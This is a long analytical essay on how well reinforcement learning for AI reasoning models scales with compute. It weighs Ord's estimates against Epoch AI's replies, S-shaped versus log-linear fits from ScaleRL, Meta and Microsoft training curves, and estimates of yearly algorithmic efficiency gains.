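Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), a reply to Ord, makes a similar complaint: the charts have few data points and unlabelled axes, and outsiders don't know the details that scaling trends often depend on. The complaint about the axes is now weak, because the November 2025 paper version of Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* reproduces an OpenAI copy of the o1 charts with relative compute marked, which confirms the factor of 100. The charts still have few data points.

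Epoch AI also suspects that the slope has improved. When RL was a tiny part of the cost of a model, OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute carefully. In one study of RL scaling, at far lower compute than o1's, a better recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If the slope for frontier RL has also doubled, and the inference slope hasn't changed, then a tenfold increase in RL compute helps as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, and the required increase in RL compute falls from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. Those are big assumptions, but a doubled slope would be enough to make Ord's conclusion much milder.

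Ord also cites OpenAI's charts of score against tokens. o3 matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts for a tenfold increase in RL. GPT-5 matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software. But OpenAI hasn't said how much RL compute GPT-5 used, so this result fits the rule only if we assume another tenfold increase. New models also bring other improvements, which Ord acknowledged in the first essay would make RL look better than it is.

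OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the length of o1's answers at each stage of training. If they grew, as R1-Zero's did, some of the gain on the RL chart came from longer thinking. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrote longer answers and solved more problems as RL on competitive programming went on. Its accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of answer length, so we can't tell from the curve how much the model would have gained had its answers stayed short. The comparison of o1 and o3 is more useful here because it takes token counts into account, and it gives the same threefold figure.

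### From 10,000 to 1,000,000

To compare RL with pretraining, Ord asks how much RL it would take to match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. The o1 charts can't show this, because neither varies pretraining.

Ord therefore uses an estimate that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute. The estimate comes from a 2021 paper by Andy Jones on AI systems that play board games and from a 2023 Epoch AI study. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so matching 1,000 times more inference compute (three orders of magnitude) would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute (six).

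The estimate of a million depends on both steps being right, and an error in either changes the exponent. With the slope from the o3 chart and the same exchange rate, the answer is about 300,000. If 100 times more training were equivalent to only 100 times more inference, it would be 10,000. The exchange rate is probably the weaker step, because it comes from two studies that predate reasoning models, and Ord applies it to the kind of inference those models introduced.

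Ord estimated that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold by October 2025, while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by a million. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of its 200,000 GPUs with five data centres of the size that trained it. Ord concluded that RL had perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase left after GPT-5. (The November version says tenfold or a hundredfold.)

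Developers only have to decide on the next tenfold increase, however, and Ord's exchange rate lets us compare its cost with that of longer answers. Let *T* be the cost of training a model at the catch-up point and *S* the cost of serving it over its lifetime. Ten times more RL raises the training cost to 5.5*T*, adding 4.5*T*. Getting the same improvement from answers 3.2 times as long adds 2.2*S*. RL is therefore cheaper if serving the model costs more than about 2.1 times as much as training it.

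Serving may well cost more than that. If inference takes 44% of OpenAI's compute, research takes the rest, and final training runs are about a tenth of research, then serving uses around eight times as much compute as the final runs. These figures come from different years and sources, so the ratio is very rough. A second tenfold increase would add another 45*T*, and would be worth buying only if serving cost at least 21 times as much as the original training. On these numbers, a developer at the catch-up point should buy only one more tenfold increase, which is close to Ord's conclusion. The calculation leaves out the extra experiments that a larger run needs, and it assumes the developer can get the chips.

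### Does inefficiency change the slope?

Ord thought there was a theoretical reason for the poor scaling. A model learns something from every token in pretraining, but in RL it may get only a single pass or fail after a very long attempt. Ord's earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative), calculates that a pass-or-fail task that takes more than a million tokens to attempt yields less than one bit of information per million tokens. In the second October essay, Ord says that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining, and that the poor scaling fits with this.

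A commenter on that essay pointed out that it doesn't follow. Suppose a score rises with the logarithm of compute, *C*, and RL wastes all but one part in *k* of it. Then

score = *a* + *b* log<sub>10</sub>(*C* ÷ *k*) = (*a* − *b* log<sub>10</sub> *k*) + *b* log<sub>10</sub> *C*

The waste lowers the whole line by a fixed amount but leaves its slope at *b*. The slope falls only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on.

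Ord accepted this and suggested a way it could happen. During R1-Zero's training, the average answer grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If the compute needed for each step grows in proportion to the number of steps before it, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundred times more compute allows only ten times more steps. If the score depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, it then rises half as fast with compute as it would if answers stayed the same length.

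This seems right, but it only partly supports Ord's figure of a million. That figure implies that RL needs three times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining, and the growing length of answers accounts for a factor of two. The commenter guessed that the true factor is between 1.5 and 2, which would mean that matching 100 times more pretraining takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL. That is still a lot of compute, but at least a hundred times less than Ord's figure.

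If this explanation is right, developers could stop answers from growing during training, or at least make sure the growth improves results enough to justify the extra compute. This matters most for very long answers, because with standard attention (the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the earlier ones), compute grows with the square of the length. Zhang and colleagues found that once answers averaged around 100,000 tokens, one RL step took about four hours on 256 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The commenter also suggested adding new tasks, because a model that trains for too long on too few tasks gets better at those tasks but not at the benchmark. As compute gets expensive, developers will find it worthwhile to spend more on new tasks instead.

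### Some scores are out of reach without RL

Another commenter objected that Ord had compared the two kinds of scaling only where both work. For any given model, longer thinking eventually stops helping, and RL may raise the level at which that happens. The commenter asked whether xAI could match the finished Grok 4 by letting the pre-RL version think for 100 times as long. If Ord's exchange rate is applied literally, that much extra thinking should make up for 10,000 times less RL.

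Without reasoning training, a model almost certainly wouldn't gain as much from extra compute, judging by the o1 announcement. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model without that training, solved 9.3% of AIME math problems with one attempt each, and 13.4% when OpenAI took the most common answer out of 64 attempts. o1 solved 74.4% with a single attempt. If GPT-4o had used extra compute as well as o1 uses longer thinking, 64 times more compute would have multiplied its odds of solving a problem by 12, but they rose by a factor of only 1.5. That gap is very large, although voting is a crude way to use compute and OpenAI hasn't said that GPT-4o was o1's base model.

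Even o1 gained much less from repeated attempts than from longer ones. Voting over 64 answers raised its score from 74% to 83%, and picking the best of 1,000 with a trained scoring model raised it to 93%. The second method gained more per tenfold increase in attempts, but each increase multiplied the odds of a correct answer by only about 1.7, less than the doubling from ten times more RL. In Ord's comparison, inference therefore beats RL only when a model that RL has already taught to reason at length reasons for longer. The scores were already high, though, and voting can't fix a problem on which the model usually makes the same mistake.

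METR (2026) gives some support to the objection in a note on how to measure ability. It sees reason to think that new models make the most difference when spending is high, where they reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price. Epoch AI agrees that RL lets models do new tasks, including many of METR's.

Ord agreed, but added that RL provides these gains largely by letting models use longer answers, which someone still has to pay for. I think this settles most of the argument, since the gain requires both RL and spending on inference.

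The commenter expected the next three orders of magnitude of RL scaling to bring at least as much improvement as the last three, because the extra training would make even longer thinking useful. But Ord doubted that customers would pay for the longer thinking.

### Who pays for longer answers?

The commenter argued that users would pay more because models that can handle longer tasks are worth more. Ord replied that many ordinary consumers pay roughly $1 a day for a subscription. If a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took 1,000 times more inference, the same usage would cost $1,000 a day. Ord estimated that many people would pay at most around $10 a day in the near future. That allows one tenfold increase, after which answers can get longer only as fast as the cost of computing them falls. Ord was less sure about businesses, and said some, perhaps in programming, might pay 100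 or 1,000 times more for a somewhat better system. Anthropic's revenue growth in early 2026 suggests that businesses were willing to pay much more in total, though not necessarily more per question.

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that people use "inference scaling" to mean both doing a bigger task and spending more on the same task. Suppose a model does a one-hour job for 5% of what a person would charge, and its successor does a ten-hour job, also for 5%. The bill is ten times higher, but so is the person's, so the model is as good a bargain as before. If the successor instead does the one-hour job more reliably for 50% of the human price, one more doubling would make it as expensive as the person.

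Greenblatt suspected that progress in 2025 was mostly of the first kind. The exceptions probably included the gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where models used much more compute relative to human cost. However, the charts in his post use invented data, so he was arguing about what to measure without measuring it.

Ord looked for the pattern in METR's data on cost and time horizon and didn't find it. The curves for OpenAI's models mostly crossed, with newer models cheaper at some task lengths and more expensive at others, and the lowest cost per hour of human work sometimes rose from one model to the next. Greenblatt answered that those curves come from cutting a model off partway through a longer attempt. A model given a large budget may leave an essential part of the task until late, so it appears useless at a low budget even if it could have worked quickly when told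 to. Ord conceded the point. Neither yet has the data to show which kind of spending contributed more.

### How quickly the price of an answer falls

Epoch AI's main objection to Ord is that high prices don't last. In April 2025, o4-mini on its high reasoning setting needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 on its low setting needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the dollar cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of fivefold a year. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, though it calls this estimate very rough.

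The cost of a task falls because developers train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones and train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Software for running models also improves, and chips get cheaper. At the fastest rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

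Ord had also allowed for falling costs, at half an order of magnitude (about threefold) a year, so the disagreement is partly over how fast they fall. Reversing a thousandfold increase in cost would take six years at Ord's rate and between three and a little over four at Epoch AI's. The difference matters to anyone waiting for a capability to become affordable, but either wait is long compared with the time between model releases.

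Epoch AI gives two reasons to doubt its own figure. Small models that learned by imitation tend to do better on benchmarks than on real work, so some of the measured saving may not carry over to real work. Models below a certain size also probably can't do long, varied tasks at all.

Falling token counts are what one would expect if Ord is right about RL, so the FrontierMath result doesn't show that his slope is wrong. The later model needed slightly more than a ninth of the tokens the earlier one used. If a tenfold increase in RL training cuts token use about threefold, RL training would need to have grown about 74-fold to produce that saving alone. Eight months of growth at the pace between o1 and o3 would be 100-fold. OpenAI probably didn't keep up that pace, and the two models differ in much besides RL, so other improvements presumably accounted for some of the saving.

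Falling prices also don't help people who want the best available result today. If each year's new capabilities take ten times more inference than the last year's, and the cost of existing ones falls tenfold a year, the price of the newest capabilities stays flat. If costs fall only fivefold, that price doubles every year. Epoch AI accepts that these costs can be high in the short run.

### Thinking longer than in training

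*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, separates thinking within the lengths a model used during RL from thinking beyond them, a distinction the discussion above does not make. If a model's rollouts never exceeded 100,000 tokens during RL, it may improve with longer thinking only up to that length, or it may still be improving at a million tokens. Tillman calls the second case compute extrapolation.

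Tillman sets the boundary, *N*, at the compute per task below which 99% of training compute was spent, so that one unusually long rollout doesn't determine it. Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of *N* at which improvement stops, such as 20 times. The slope is the model's rate of improvement beyond *N* as a fraction of the rate its earlier trend predicts. For instance, o1 gained about 30 points on AIME per tenfold increase in thinking. With a slope of 0.5, it would gain 15 points per tenfold increase beyond *N*, about as much as it gained from ten times more RL.

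Tillman believes o1 and R1 couldn't extrapolate, and that developers began to master extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. Extrapolation is probably easiest in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can check whether it is making progress.

If a model can't extrapolate to answers longer than those it trained on, the developer has to train it on rollouts of about a million tokens to make million-token answers useful. Each extension therefore raises the cost of training as well as the cost of use. With a model that can extrapolate, the developer can train on short rollouts and let customers pay for long ones, so gains from longer thinking can continue after RL compute has stopped growing quickly. In that case, Ord's worry about the cost of use becomes more serious, while the limit on RL compute matters less.

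Zhang and colleagues' programming system looks like an example. Training on much longer answers would have taken too much compute, so they had the model run 16 attempts in parallel, each with up to 16 rounds of writing a solution, checking it and revising it. This used a lot of tokens, 7.6 million per problem on average, which was well over ten times what they could use in training. The system submitted one final answer per problem and solved as many problems as the underlying model did when it got credit for any correct solution among 16 attempts. The extra compute was useful only because they had already used RL to train the model to check and revise its work.

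Outsiders mostly can't tell which kind of scaling a new model shows, because developers don't publish the distribution of compute per task in training.

### An experiment that would separate the two

A developer could answer much of this question by saving copies of one model during RL and testing each copy at several answer lengths. Comparing copies at the same length would show the effect of RL, and comparing one copy's scores across lengths would show the effect of longer thinking. *T1*, a 2025 paper on scaling RL and inference, includes a small version of this test. It plots AIME scores for the model before RL and at 30%, 60%, 90% and 100% of its RL steps, with limits on answer length from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

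Testing Ord's numbers would need copies of the model that span several orders of magnitude of RL compute, not just the last two-thirds of one run. The test would also have to include the base model, with the best available methods for using extra compute, because the Claude comparison lacks the base model's score at long thinking lengths. Thinking lengths should extend beyond the longest rollouts in training, to measure Tillman's ceiling and slope.

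The results depend heavily on how the experimenter limits answer length. Cutting a model off at 1,000 tokens when it has learned to write 16,000 makes RL look harmful at short lengths, which is Greenblatt's complaint about METR's curves. A better method would be to tell the model its token limit in advance and train it to work within different limits. A second set of runs, with answer length fixed throughout RL, would test whether growing answers cause the poor slope. If they do, the slope in those runs should be about twice as steep.

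If Ord's rule holds, each tenfold increase in RL will let a model reach the same scores with about a third as many tokens, and change little else. If the first commenter on the plateau was right, more RL will also raise the score at which longer thinking stops helping, and no amount of thinking will bring earlier copies of the model up to the later ones. Ord notes that the companies could easily do this analysis because they have the base models and the training curves, but they keep that data confidential. A comparison of public models would also include the effects of every other improvement made between releases.

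## Do returns to RL compute hold steady or flatten?

Returns to RL compute flatten when the tasks, base model and training recipe stay fixed. Meta and Microsoft have nevertheless published curves on which scores keep rising by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. Both findings can be right, because a developer can change the tasks, base model and recipe as training goes on, and several such changes raise the level at which the gains stop.

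### Why the shape of the curve matters

If returns are log-linear, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same gain, so slower growth in compute delays the gains but doesn't end them. If performance instead follows an S-shaped curve, it rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off towards a ceiling. Well past the midpoint, each tenfold increase adds much less than the one before, so rapid progress from scaling RL can end while the developer still has plenty of chips.

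Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study done largely at Meta, describe the S-shaped curve with this formula:

*R*(*C*) = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) ÷ (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub> ÷ *C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

*C* is the RL compute spent so far and *R*(*C*) is the resulting score. *R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting score, *A* is the ceiling, and *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. *B* sets the steepness. With *B* = 1, a model reaches 91% of its eventual gain at ten times the midpoint compute, and with *B* = 2 it reaches 99%. (Ord's estimate that ten times more RL doubles the odds of a right answer is the same formula with a starting score of 0, a ceiling of 100% and a *B* of about 0.3.)

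Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, *B* is 1 and the midpoint is about 3,160 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). A researcher with only the scores from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours could just as well draw a straight line through the first and last scores.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | S-shaped curve (%) | Log-linear curve (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| 1,780 | 34.4 | 34.8 |
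| 3,160 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 5,620 | 45.6 | 45.2 |
| 10,000 | 50.4 | 50.4 |
| 100,000 | 58.8 | 71.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 59.9 | 91.9 |

Over the first tenfold increase in compute, the curves differ by at most about 0.4 points, which is roughly the random error in a score based on 16,000 attempts. Over the next hundredfold increase, the log-linear curve gains about 42 points and the S-shaped curve gains about 9.

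If RL compute kept growing as fast as it did between o1 and o3, those two orders of magnitude would take eight months, and a developer who had relied on the wrong curve would soon find out. If it grew fourfold a year, they would take more than three years.

### A run that levelled off

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. In most runs, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a public set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems, had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps, and scored it by the share of those attempts that were right.

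"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" started with a basic recipe similar to GRPO and tested single changes to it in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. It then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and checked it by reverting one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. A curve of performance against compute, fitted to the first half of these longer runs, closely predicted the second half.

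The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000, leaving out the erratic first 1,500, and got a ceiling of 64.5%. The later scores again stayed close to the curve. They also trained a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, for 45,000 GPU-hours, and its scores stayed close to a curve fitted to the first 16,000.

A power law, which researchers normally use for pretraining, did much worse than the S-shaped curve. Fitted to the same part of the longest run, it predicted a ceiling of 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,500 lowered the predicted ceiling to 74% but didn't change the S-shaped curve's.

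The prediction for the longest run was easier to get right than it sounds. With the fitted values (*B* of 1.70 and a midpoint of about 10,900 GPU-hours), the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, so the second half of the run added at most about three points to its score.

Still, the result is strong evidence against log-linear returns in this setting. A log-linear extrapolation from the fitted curve's values at 5,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours would have predicted a gain more than four times as large from that last doubling.

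The implications for frontier models are less clear. At a tenth of the chips' peak speed, 100,000 GPU-hours is about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used in the largest training runs of early 2025. The successful predictions also reached only two to three times beyond the fitted data, whereas a forecast of how long RL scaling can continue has to cover orders of magnitude.

### What moved the ceiling

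Khatri and colleagues repeated one run three times and put the margin of error on the ceiling at about two points. Several changes moved it by more than that:

| Setting | Ceiling | Steepness (*B*) | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL with the 8-billion-parameter model | 61.0% | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 64.5% | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| 2,048 attempts per step instead of 768 | 64.5% | 1.70 | 10,909 |
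| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Longer rollouts and larger batches raise the performance ceiling but delay the gains. At 2,542 GPU-hours, the standard run has made half of its eventual gain, while the large-batch run has made only about 8% of its own. A developer who chose between them after a short test would probably pick the one with the lower ceiling. Using a larger model raised the ceiling most, and the larger model passed the small model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

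Two more technical choices mattered in the early tests. One was the loss function, the formula that turns scores into updates. Replacing a popular variant of GRPO's loss function with either of two newer functions raised the ceiling substantially.

The other was numerical precision. The software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is very sensitive to the mismatch. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Anyone who had seen only the first run might have concluded that 52% was the most RL could achieve on these problems, even though rounding caused much of the shortfall.

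Other choices mostly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. These choices included how to average the loss over rollouts, how to normalise the scores, and whether to penalise long answers.

But choices don't divide neatly into those that affect the ceiling and those that affect the speed. When Khatri and colleagues reverted single choices in the finished recipe, all the ceilings stayed within the margin of error. Even going back to the older loss function only lowered *B* from 2.01 to 1.77. A poor choice that would lower a weaker recipe's ceiling by several points evidently has little effect on the ceiling of a good one.

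Some weaker recipes never reached a plateau. The basic one became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, once the length limit was cutting off more than a tenth of the rollouts. A score that stops rising for this reason is evidence about the training software, but very little evidence about returns to compute.

### Steady climbs at Meta and Microsoft

*Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta's announcement of a model from its rebuilt training system, plots log-linear gains from RL against training steps, though the text doesn't say how many steps. The gains are in pass@1 and pass@16, the shares of problems the model solves on a single attempt and at least once in 16 attempts. Both are measured on the training data, so the gains could partly reflect familiarity with those problems, but a second plot shows accuracy also rising smoothly on tasks that were not in the training data.

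Training steps are an awkward measure of compute, because a step takes more compute when answers are longer. Meta penalised long thinking when it trained Muse Spark. On tests such as AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes log-linear climbs in pass@1 over "many thousands of steps" on AIME 2025, a hard subset of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, and SWE-bench Verified. For the first two, each point averages three neighbouring saved copies of the model, which smooths the curve.

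The climb on mathematics and programming took more than one run, and the settings changed along the way. When training collapsed or a new base model became available, Microsoft AI collected rollouts from the training so far, typically about a million successful ones, fine-tuned a base model on them, and resumed RL from there. It also raised the limit on answer length in stages, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000.

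Khatri and colleagues found that longer rollouts and a larger model both raise the performance ceiling. A better base model of the same size plausibly does too. So Microsoft's straight line may well consist of several curves, each of which would have flattened if Microsoft had kept the same settings.

Microsoft also trained on far more problems, with over 5 million in mathematics and science and another 160,000 in competitive programming. The longest ScaleRL run had about 52,000. If each step used 128 problems with 16 attempts each, its 7,400 steps went through the whole set about 18 times. Hard problems came up more often than that because the recipe dropped easy ones. Some of the flattening may therefore come from repeating the same problems.

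The two efforts also differ greatly in scale. Microsoft's largest RL job ran on 4,864 chips, which would use 100,000 GPU-hours in less than a day.

### Both curves on the same runs

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two shapes directly. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems using GRPO, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. Each step used 512 problems with 16 rollouts per problem. They fitted both curves to benchmark scores from the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the GPU-hours.

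The first 200 steps hardly distinguish an S-shaped curve from a log-linear one. On AIME 2024, the S-shaped curve explained 98.1% of the variation in the mathematics run's scores, and the log-linear curve explained 98.2%.

Over the next 150 steps, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear prediction than to the S-shaped one. The run with added programming problems began to level off, and the S-shaped curve predicted its later scores better on average, as well as on two mathematics benchmarks (MATH500 and AIME) and one planning benchmark (ACPBench). In both runs, predictions were more reliable for mathematics than for coding and planning.

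With only one run of each kind, we can't tell whether the programming problems caused the difference. The mixed run had also been improving faster on AIME 2024, by about 22 points per tenfold increase in GPU-hours, compared with 13 for the other run. The mixed run may simply have been further along its curve.

The fitted ceilings deserve little trust. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, the ceiling was 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours but 38.0% when they measured it in steps. The model scored 36.7% at step 200, so the first ceiling leaves room for a substantial gain and the second almost none. For the mathematics run on MATH500, the fitted ceiling was 100%, the highest value the procedure allowed. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as long-run limits. The 64.5% from the longest ScaleRL run is much more reliable, because that model had visibly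 stopped improving.

The fitted slopes against steps are about 1.4 times the slopes against GPU-hours. This implies that later steps needed more compute than earlier ones, and that ten times as many steps took roughly 25 times as much compute. If Muse Spark's answers also grew longer overall, it gained less per tenfold increase in compute than per tenfold increase in steps, which is what Meta plotted.

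Cheng and colleagues also explain mathematically why both shapes fit so well over a short range. In their simplified model, an AI system picks a strategy and then carries it out, and RL makes it more likely to pick a useful one. Both curves approximate the resulting rise in the score, and the error shrinks with the square of the range that the fit covers.

In one example, the chance of picking a useful strategy rises from 65% to 95%, and the error is at most 4.9 points for the S-shaped curve and 1.8 for the log-linear one. We should therefore expect either curve to fit closely over a short range, so a close fit there is hardly evidence for one over the other.

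### A ceiling on one set of tasks

The S-shaped formula describes a fixed model learning from fixed data. A model can stop improving under those conditions and still be able to learn a lot from other tasks. It may already solve nearly every problem in the set, as MAI-Thinking-1 does with its 97.0% on AIME 2025. Some of the answers in the set may be wrong, a possibility Microsoft built a check for. The model also learns less from a fixed set as it solves more of the problems on every attempt.

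After gains level off on easier tasks, they can resume on harder ones. Suppose a developer has three sets of problems of equal size, and the score on each follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100% with *B* = 2. The midpoints are at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Easy set (%) | Medium set (%) | Hard set (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
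| 10,000 | 99 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 99 | 50 | 83 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

Between 1,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, the average rises 33 points with each tenfold increase in compute, following an almost exactly straight line, even though each of the three sets flattens. After 100,000 GPU-hours the average flattens too, unless the developer adds a fourth, harder set. If returns at the frontier are log-linear for this reason, they will stay log-linear only while developers can find suitably harder tasks for each tenfold increase in compute.

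The example assumes that the model can learn the harder sets. If it never produces a successful rollout, more problems of the same kind won't help, and the developer may need a better base model. Llama 4 Scout's ceiling was ten points above the small model's on the same mathematics problems, so the small model's ceiling was at least partly due to the model rather than the tasks.

A score can also keep rising on one set of tasks after broader progress has stopped. In the ScaleRL experiments, runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their scores on held-out problems from the training set kept rising. Cheng and colleagues also found that gains in mathematics sometimes came with losses in other fields.

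## Can better training algorithms make up for slower compute growth?

Better algorithms can make up for part of the slowdown in RL compute growth, but they would have to improve far faster than the central published estimates suggest to make up for all of it.

Growth in compute and growth in efficiency multiply to give growth in effective compute, so:

months per tenfold increase = 12 ÷ log<sub>10</sub>(yearly compute growth × yearly efficiency gain)

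If compute grows fourfold a year and training becomes six times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 24-fold a year, and a tenfold increase takes just under 9 months instead of 20.

Nine months is still more than twice the four months between o1 and o3, and this comparison overstates how much efficiency helps, because algorithms were presumably improving back then too. Suppose they improved sixfold a year in both periods. Effective RL compute would have grown 6,000-fold a year at the o3 pace, or 3.8 orders of magnitude, and would now grow by 1.4 orders of magnitude a year. A model that gains ten points per tenfold increase would go from gaining 38 points a year to 14, a drop of 63%, compared with 80% if efficiency never improved. To avoid any drop, the yearly efficiency gain would have to rise from sixfold to 1,500-fold.

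### How fast efficiency improves

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale and assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is the return to compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share a recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six.

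The estimate depends heavily on *k*. The three Llama generations on their own give yearly gains of 5, 4 and 20 times, and the full range is 1 to 50 times.

The sixfold gain also may not hold for RL. Llama has no clear reasoning model, so *k* mostly measures the return to pretraining compute. A reasoning model that scores much higher for slightly more training compute raises *b*, so part of the gain may come from the arrival of RL. A forecaster who multiplies RL compute growth by six could therefore be counting RL twice.

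Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year with post-training included, and an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but warns that developers publish too little about post-training compute to establish a trend. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16- to 60-fold by measuring how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post objected that a few models, notably Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, which makes the next models look like a huge improvement.

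A low estimate comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, in which Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, that is a 44-fold gain in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The experiment covers only pretraining and uses fairly easy benchmarks, so it can't rule out faster gains at the frontier.

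| Yearly efficiency gain | Months per tenfold increase, compute growing fourfold a year | Months per tenfold increase, compute constant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Never |
| 2-fold | 13 | 40 |
| 6-fold | 9 | 15 |
| 10-fold | 7 | 12 |
| 50-fold | 5 | 7 |

### What the first reasoning models were worth

RL was itself a large efficiency gain when it arrived. Epoch AI fitted a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across three mathematics and science benchmarks, and for both GPT and Claude models, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

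A tenfold gain equals 20 months of compute growth at fourfold a year. But Epoch AI roughly estimates that longer thinking accounts for half of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which leaves about a threefold gain (the square root of ten) from RL training alone. Ord's correction for answer length showed that some of that threefold gain also came from longer answers.

Epoch AI might instead have underestimated the gain, because it ignored improvements in pretraining algorithms when it fitted the curve. Either way, developers could get this gain only once, by adding RL to a model that had none. After the catch-up point, progress depends on improving the RL of models that already have plenty.

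### How developers save RL compute

One method is to choose tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model. According to Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a pass-or-fail attempt can provide a full bit of information only when the model succeeds half the time. The maximum falls to 0.47 bits at a 90% success rate and 0.08 bits at 99%.

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed. If it solves a task 99% of the time, this happens in about 85% of groups of 16 attempts. Suppose half of a developer's tasks are this easy and the model solves each of the others 50% of the time. Dropping the easy tasks would give about 1.7 times as many useful groups for the same number of attempts. A developer who was already choosing tasks well would save less.

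Developers can also reduce the time chips sit idle. Rollouts differ in length, and in the simplest setup every chip waits for the longest one to finish before the model updates. If the average rollout takes ten minutes and the longest takes thirty, a chip that handles one rollout at a time is busy for only a third of the step on average. Developers can instead start new rollouts immediately and train the model on some that a slightly older version produced. In this example, that could save up to two-thirds of the chip time. But older rollouts are less representative of what the current model would do, so developers have to limit how old they get.

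This saves chip time without reducing the number of FLOPs, and the total saving is limited. By Denain and Wu's figures, eliminating the cost gap between an RL FLOP and a pretraining FLOP would give a one-time gain of a factor of 2.3 to 7.

Lower numerical precision also saves chip time. According to Nesov's reply to backslashN, Nvidia's newer Rubin chips do 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, up from about twice as fast on older chips. Those are peak speeds, so real runs probably gain less. Rounding also lowered the performance ceiling in the ScaleRL experiments, so a developer who cuts precision in the wrong place could lose more performance than the saved chip time can make up for.

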